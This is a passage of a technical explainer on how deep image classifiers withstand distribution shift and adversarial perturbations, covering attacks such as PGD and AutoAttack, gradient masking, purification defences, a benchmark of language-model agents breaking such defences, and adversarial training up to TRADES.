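# Robustness of deep neural networks to distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

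## What are distribution shift, adversarial perturbation and robustness?

A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Robustness is how well a trained network keeps its accuracy when its inputs differ from those examples. Researchers have concentrated on two kinds of difference. In a distribution shift, the inputs come from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital or camera. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone makes to an input to cause an error. Researchers have studied both mainly in image classification, where the network gives each picture one label from a fixed list.

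A classifier computes a score for every label and predicts the label with the highest score. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label: the usual one, cross-entropy, is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the network $f_\theta$ to lower the average loss over $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its correct label:

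$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that it assumes training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. If this holds and a network classifies 95% of 10,000 fresh test images correctly, its accuracy on further images from that distribution is almost certainly within half a percentage point of 95%. This guarantee covers only the average accuracy on that distribution. It does not limit the error on any other distribution, and it allows errors on inputs so rare that they hardly affect the average.

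### Kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(x,y)$, factors into either $P(x)P(y|x)$ or $P(y)P(x|y)$. The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes while the correct label for a given input, $P(y|x)$, stays the same. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives the example of a traffic sign classifier trained on images from a place where it rarely snows. A stop sign in heavy snow is still a stop sign, but it looks unlike anything in the training set.

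In label shift, the frequency of the labels, $P(y)$, changes while the appearance of each class stays the same. Patients with influenza have the same symptoms in July as in January, but far more patients have influenza in January, so a diagnostic model trained on July patients will miss cases in January.

Under concept shift, the relation $P(y|x)$ changes. Adhikarla and colleagues give the example of stock prediction, where signals that used to come before a rise may come before a fall after a market upheaval. Handling the old data more carefully doesn't help, because its labels are now wrong.

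Inputs may also belong to classes that were absent from training. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs must label a rabbit as one or the other. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) call this semantic shift. The usual aim is to detect such inputs, since the network has no correct label to give them.

Karunanayake and colleagues count adversarial perturbations as a form of covariate shift, because the true label stays the same, and distinguish them from other covariate shifts by the malicious intent behind them. But their survey also uses "adversarial" more loosely. It describes a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a Tesla's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, as a "natural adversarial example". Nobody had designed that input to fool the car, so by the definitions used here it was an ordinary distribution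 shift.

### Adversarial perturbations and threat models

Suppose a network classifies an image $x$ correctly as $y$. A perturbation $\delta$ is adversarial if the network gives $x+\delta$ a different label and $\delta$ is small, which researchers express as

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the perturbation $\delta$, and the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any number in the input, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change every number by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so an $\ell_2$ budget lets the attacker make large changes to a few numbers or small changes to many.

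Digital images usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the range 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 therefore means that each colour value can rise or fall by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. An image in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74. An attacker could instead use the same $\ell_2$ length to turn one black pixel fully white, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids.

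*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified the $\ell_\infty$ norm by arguing that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image discards any finer detail. A perturbation budget of 8/255 exceeds that limit, and the justification for it is the looser claim that people would still give the image the same label.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish three levels of knowledge in *Wild Patterns*. A white-box attacker knows the network completely, including its weights, so this setting is used for worst-case tests. A gray-box attacker typically knows the kind of model but not its weights or training data, and can train a substitute on similar data and attack that. A black-box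 attacker can only send queries and observe the answers, though Biggio and Roli note that even this attacker knows what the system is for and that its inputs are pixels. Outside vision, a norm may be the wrong description of what an attacker can do. For example, someone hiding malicious code in a PDF file can add content but cannot easily remove any without breaking the file.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs from the training distribution. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. A better attack can only lower this figure. Most evaluations use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, or AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks.

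The first adversarial attacks were on spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Biggio and Roli recount this history to correct the belief that the field began in 2014. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) used gradient descent within a maximum distance from the original input to evade support vector machines and neural networks, on handwritten digits and PDF malware. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a series of ordinary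 photographs "ostrich" after changes that the eye could hardly detect. They also found that perturbations made for one network often fooled another, even one trained on different data. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation for adversarial examples and a much faster attack.

### Two goals in one form

Let $P$ be the training distribution. Robustness to distribution shift asks for low expected loss on some other distribution $Q$:

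$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$$

Adversarial robustness keeps the original distribution and asks for low loss at the worst point in a ball around each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Both are cases of a single problem, in which the designer fixes a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

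$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$$

For distribution shift, $\mathcal{U}$ contains the distributions the network might be used on, such as one for each hospital that may buy the system. For adversarial robustness, $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that results from moving each input of $P$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label. The attacker chooses $\delta$ separately for each example, so the worst distribution in this set is the one where every example is perturbed by its worst $\delta$, and the third formula becomes the second.

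Despite their shared form, the two problems differ in how well researchers know $\mathcal{U}$. The threat model defines an adversarial $\mathcal{U}$ exactly, and a researcher can search it by computer. Under distribution shift, researchers mostly have to guess which future hospitals or weather conditions the set should include.

Calling a network "robust" therefore means little without specifying the set of input changes. Ben Braiek and Khomh define a model as robust if a specified range of input changes does not push its performance below a stated tolerance. They also require good accuracy on the training distribution. Adhikarla and colleagues disagree, and count a model that does equally badly in training and testing as robust because its performance is consistent. Whether clean accuracy counts can change how networks rank. One simple robustness score divides accuracy on altered data by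 accuracy on clean data. A network that falls from 95% to 76% scores 0.80 and one that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.90, even though the first is more accurate on both kinds of data. Reporting both accuracies avoids this problem.

### Why small changes add up

Random noise is less effective than adversarial perturbation at making a classifier fail. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

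Goodfellow and colleagues start their explanation with a linear score, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker raises the score most by giving each $\delta_i$ size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its weight. Every term is then positive, and the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights.

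Take a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 8/255 per input. The aligned perturbation moves the score by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

If the signs are random instead, most terms cancel, and the typical movement grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017 .$$

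Both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount, yet the first has 55 times the effect. In a two-class model that turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a shift of 0.96 in the score can lower confidence in the right class from 62% to 38%. The ratio grows with resolution, reaching nearly 390 at 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger photographs.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that popular designs are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to small perturbations, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient of the loss in place of a linear model's weights and takes one step, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it caused a simple softmax classifier of handwritten digits to misclassify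 99.9% of the perturbed images.

The attack's success is good evidence that gradients point in harmful directions, but weaker evidence that networks are linear near their inputs. Linearity can be tested directly in the many networks that are made of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the pieces along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, so no single linear function covers the whole path, and attack directions tended to cross more pieces than random directions did. Neighbouring pieces can still have similar slopes, so the arithmetic above may hold approximately.

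### Shortcuts and non-robust features

The weights in the linear example are given. Two further accounts offer possible reasons why training would produce weights that fail in this way, and both start from the fact that learning any pattern that predicts the label can reduce average loss.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both features matched the labels throughout the training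 data, so the network could not have learned from that data which one its designers intended.

The same problem occurs with real data. Photographs of cows usually contain grass, and networks often fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

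Networks rely more on a simple spurious feature than on a more informative one that is harder to learn, according to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of the traces that cameras leave in images. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for a small case. The true label depends on whether two bits differ, so neither bit is useful alone. A third feature is linearly correlated with the label, but only by coincidence in the data. In a two-layer network under ordinary gradient training, this third feature competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. The setting is much simpler than a modern image classifier, but the proof shows that the training procedure itself can cause the preference for simple spurious features.

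Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a related account of adversarial perturbations. They treat a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one, with labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

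$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. It predicts the label on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse that relationship. Standard training does not discourage such features, since only usefulness lowers the loss. A non-robust feature also differs from a shortcut like the grass behind a cow, because it keeps predicting the label on new images from the training distribution, and may do so on images from elsewhere, unless someone perturbs them.

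Their best-known experiment tests whether these features are real patterns in the data. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. For example, the network might now classify a picture of a dog as a cat, even though it still looked like a dog. They then labelled every perturbed image with its target class, so the labels looked wrong to a human, and trained a new network from scratch on these images alone. On ordinary test images with correct labels, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

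A harder version of the experiment relabelled the training images in a fixed pattern, with every dog labelled a cat, every cat a ship, and so on. The visible content of the images then predicted the new labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would give wrong answers on the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the new network must have learned something from the perturbations that holds for unaltered photographs.

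Some visible information may leak into the random-target version of the experiment, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a calculation by Gabriel Goh that such leakage would produce only a small amount of accuracy. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn anything general, so non-robust features are not the only source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features should be called useful at all, since the original experiment extracted them from supervised classifiers and then measured their usefulness by training more supervised classifiers. The experiment shows that different classifiers pick up the same fragile patterns, which is enough to explain why attacks transfer between them, but it doesn't show whether the patterns are useful for anything else.

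### Superposition

A more recent account places the cause in the way a network stores information. Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations, and when there are more directions than dimensions they cannot all be at right angles. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and unit direction $v_i$, then reading off feature $j$ gives

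$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i \,(v_j\cdot v_i) .$$

The sum is interference from the other features. On natural inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that the interference adds up, much as in the linear example.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Training the toy networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they used a proxy for superposition, which was how hard the activations were to reconstruct from a small number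 of features. The activations of adversarially trained versions were easier to reconstruct. They also reinterpret the experiment with the wrong labels, suggesting that the perturbations carry interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) derived the best attack on a small linear network from the angles between its features. The perturbations found by PGD closely matched this attack, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features.

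Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to a pattern in the data, which a network would still use even if it had spare capacity, whereas on the superposition view the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it shares. Evidence from image classifiers partly supports the superposition view. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output and measured how well interference between the classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, so interference at the output explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions there. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, compressed the representation into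 about six effective dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

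## How are adversarial perturbations found, and how is a defence tested?

An attacker looks for a perturbation within the budget that makes the loss as high as possible. Nobody can compute the exact worst perturbation for a large network in a reasonable time, so most attacks approximate it by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, computes this gradient. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly.

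### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the whole budget $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it also works well on deep networks. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of test images. Its weakness is that it relies on slopes measured at the original image, and a deep network's slopes may be different a distance $\varepsilon$ away.

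PGD takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed range with the nearest point inside it. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget this just means clipping: any pixel value that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ goes back to exactly $\varepsilon$ from where it started.

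Consider an image with only two pixels. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the changes to them in units of $\varepsilon$, so that both must lie between −1 and 1, and suppose the loss rises by

$$u_1 + 0.2\,u_2 - 0.5\,u_1 u_2 .$$

At the original image both slopes are positive (1 and 0.2), so the one-step method goes straight to the corner (1, 1), where the loss has risen by 0.7. PGD with a step size of half the budget takes a different path:

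| Step | Start | Slopes there | Before projection | After projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1, 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.475 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75, −0.05 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.3 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1.15 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.25, −0.3 | (1.5, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.3 |

After the first step, the slope for the second pixel turns negative, so PGD reverses direction on that pixel. In the third step, the first pixel exceeds the budget and the projection brings it back to 1. The attack ends at the corner of the square with the highest loss, and raises the loss nearly twice as much as the one-step method does.

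PGD can still stop at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss although a higher point exists elsewhere. Researchers therefore usually run it several times from random starting points and keep the best result. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of five images, the runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Later attacks added momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), momentum makes iterative attacks more effective.

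### Full access, queries and transfer

Both methods need the network's weights to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker who sees the scores can instead try random changes to parts of the image, keeping each one that lowers the correct label's score relative to the others. This typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries per image.

An attacker can also run PGD on a substitute network and send the results to the target. Such transfer attacks are usually weaker than attacks with full access to the target. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples kept 46% accuracy under full-access attacks and 64% under transfer attacks. The choice of substitute matters too. Goodfellow and colleagues made perturbed digits on an ordinary network and on one trained to resist their attack. The resistant network misclassified 19.6% of the digits made on the ordinary one, while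 the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the resistant one.

An attacker with full access to the network can also use query-based and transfer attacks, so a test with full access should never give a higher robust accuracy than a test without it. When it does, the gradient attack has failed for some reason other than the network's robustness.

### Why a failed attack proves little

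To show that a defence doesn't work, one successful attack is enough. To show that it does work, the defender would have to rule out every allowed perturbation, and a failed search can't do that. (A mathematical proof can, at a cost in accuracy and scale.)

A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. The documentation of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, gives a small example (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), in which one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is attacked on 50 images with a budget of 8/255. A basic PGD attack leaves 29 images correctly classified, or 58%. A better-tuned version of PGD leaves 27, and repeating it with a different loss function breaks one more, leaving 26, or 52%. The basic attack overestimated robustness by six points here, but for many published defences the overestimate has been nearly all of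 the claimed robustness.

The usual reason is gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless for finding the adversarial perturbations that exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always rounds to the same level, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD doesn't change the image. A larger change can still move a pixel to the next level and fool the classifier.

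Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which the design of a defence causes this, and a way round each:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attacker runs the defence normally to get the prediction, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns nearly the same image it received, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1 and use the classifier's gradient at $g(x)$.
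- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomly transform the input or the network. A gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next draw, so the attacker averages over many.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that run a long loop before classifying. The gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up on its way back through the loop. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of variables that avoid differentiating through it.

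They tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all meant to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of four of these to 0% and of two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits, but only because imperfections in its implementation hindered an attack that in theory reduces it to zero. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, about what they had reported.

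Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a defence is masking its gradients. One-step attacks may do better than attacks with many steps, or random guessing may find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. The attack's success rate should rise with the budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else. If accuracy stays above zero even then, the attack is broken. These checks are easy to run, but Athalye and colleagues warn that they may not catch every case.

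Other defences failed both before and after the ICLR ones. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017. By 2020 most researchers knew that they should test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke thirteen more defences whose designers had attempted such tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that new defences are still being proposed and broken, and names adversarial training as the approach that has held up empirically. However, Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods, cites work from 2025 in which TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masked gradients under some training settings.

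### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Part of the problem was that designers chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, proposed a fixed test that leaves nothing to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings for every network:

1. **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a rule that adjusts the step size as the attack proceeds.
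2. **Targeted APGD-DLR** is the same method with a different loss, run towards each of nine wrong labels. If a network's scores are very large, cross-entropy is so close to zero that its gradient disappears in rounding error. The DLR loss divides the gap between scores by their spread, so multiplying every score by a constant has no effect on it.
3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen label, again for nine labels, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
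4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it, because attacks with similar overall success rates often succeed on different images. Including Square Attack also gives some protection against masked gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences and, as Talluri recounts, got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

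RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and had evaluated more than 120 when its paper appeared. To keep the results comparable, it requires that networks generally have non-zero gradients with respect to their input, are deterministic, so that the same image always gets the same scores, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules exclude some possible defences, but preferred this to the risk of drastically overestimating robustness. They argue that defences which break the rules often just make gradient attacks harder, except for some that come with proofs of robustness, such as those that classify many noisy copies of an image.

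### Why adaptive attacks are still needed

A fixed test can miss weaknesses even in networks that meet its requirements. Many attack losses subtract the correct label's score from a wrong label's score, and if the gradient of one score is much larger than the other's, it can pull the attack in a poor direction. Talluri describes an attack aimed at these "imbalanced gradients", which handles the two scores separately and did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Designers may also tune new defences to the test. For both reasons, Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and RobustBench is meant to list the lowest accuracy that anyone has found.

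Adaptive attacks are the main evidence about the robustness of defences that the rules exclude. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that these attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied.

As a defence, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a CIFAR-10 classifier from units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*). Its accuracy was 76.6% under AutoAttack-rand, a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences that averages gradients over repeated draws, here 20. But PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, without using the defended network, reduced its accuracy to 70.6%. A transfer attack that beats an attack with full access to the network is a warning sign of gradient masking. Other checks were more reassuring, since accuracy fell steadily as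 PGD took more steps and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks. Habibi and colleagues note that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further.

### Purification

Purification keeps the classifier unchanged and tries to clean the image before classification. A generative model trained to produce realistic images turns the input into a similar image that looks like its training data, and the classifier labels the result. This is meant to remove the perturbation, since ordinary images don't contain such patterns. Two of the seven ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, already worked this way.

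The best-known later version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure first adds random noise to the input to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. The amount of noise is a compromise, because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases the object.

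DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.29% under AutoAttack-rand with a budget of 8/255. RobustBench would exclude it for its randomness alone. It is also difficult to attack properly, because the gradient has to pass back through the whole denoising process and the added noise makes each run different. Early evaluations only approximated the gradient and tried too few runs. Suppose a perturbed image is still misclassified after purification in one run out of ten. A test with a single run will usually count that image as safe, but an attacker who can submit it 20 times will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

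Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults in 2025. According to Talluri, the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. It collapsed even in versions that purify an image several times and take a majority vote, which should have removed most of the benefit of a lucky draw. Xiao and colleagues independently confirmed the result. In 2026, Habibi and colleagues still used the original figure of 71.29% as the score to beat, so their comparison is weak evidence of how their defence would rank against purification under the stronger attacks.

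### Can language models break defences?

If every defence needs its own attack, testing depends on a few experts with time to spare. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language models could attack the defences instead. The team began with 612,495 preprints, narrowed them to 211 diverse defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still didn't run after several hours of effort. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers, to which the team added 24 simplified defences from a course on evaluating robustness.

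A language-model agent, which can read files and run code, receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed versions of the images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This standard is lenient compared with the near-zero accuracies of the ICLR study, but a program can check it. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the 51 real implementations, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages: get the defence running, make it differentiable, try the one-step attack, then extend it to PGD.

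With this agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but 13% of the real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations. (The paper is inconsistent about the 13%, since its detailed results give 6 of 51 and a figure caption gives 9.) Because the exercises are rewritten versions of real published defences, the gap suggests that much of the difficulty comes from working with research code.

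Attempts failed at each of the four stages. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It produced a working one-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Other failures concerned robustness itself. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could follow them without getting closer to an adversarial example, and it never found the fix. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which a model might have memorised, but giving the agent the relevant attack paper didn't significantly improve its results.

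The final version, which Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, has higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Language models have become much better at software work since then, so 37% is probably well below what current agents could do. Even 37% weakens the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. However, a defence that survives such an agent could still fail against a different attack.

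## How does adversarial training work, and how much robustness does it give?

Adversarial training is training on perturbed inputs that an attack generates against the network as it learns. It tries to solve the min-max problem for adversarial robustness, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_\delta \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)]$, where $\delta$ must stay within the budget. PGD approximates the inner maximisation, and the outer minimisation changes the weights so that the loss on the perturbed examples falls. A typical update on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

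1. Take a batch of images, often 128 or more, and give each one a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run PGD for ten steps against the network with its current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights to lower this loss. Throw the perturbed images away, because they may not fool the new weights.

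The update treats each perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If exactly one perturbation maximises the loss, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient computed with that perturbation held fixed. PGD only approximates this perturbation, so the justification is approximate too. If the attack is too weak, training may lower the loss at the points the attack finds but leave it high elsewhere in the allowed range.

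Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A rough count gives about the same figure. An ordinary step has three parts that take similar amounts of computation, or one unit each: the forward pass, the gradients with respect to the activations, and those with respect to the weights. A PGD step needs only the first two, so ten of them take 20 units. Updating the weights on both the clean and the perturbed copy of each image takes another six, for a total of 26 units, compared with three for an ordinary step.

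Some versions of adversarial training use less compute. RobustBench marks three of its CIFAR-10 entries as fast adversarial training, with robust accuracies of 43% to 45%. This is about the same as the 44% it lists for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but far below the best later results.

### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES in 2019. It splits the loss into one term for accuracy and another for stability:

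$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for the input $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_c p_c \ln(p_c/q_c)$, is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they differ. The stability term contains no label, so it penalises any change in the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this term relative to accuracy.

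Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under the worst perturbation. The accuracy term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With $\beta = 5$, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the total TRADES loss is 1.24. A network that gives 0.7 on both images has a lower loss, 0.36, despite its lower confidence on the clean image. If $\beta$ is below about 1.1, the first network has the lower loss.

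RobustBench lists the original TRADES network with 84.9% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network of Mądry and colleagues has the same architecture and scores 87.1% and 44.0%. TRADES thus appears to gain nine points of robust accuracy and lose two points of clean accuracy, but the loss function may not account for all of the gain.

### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

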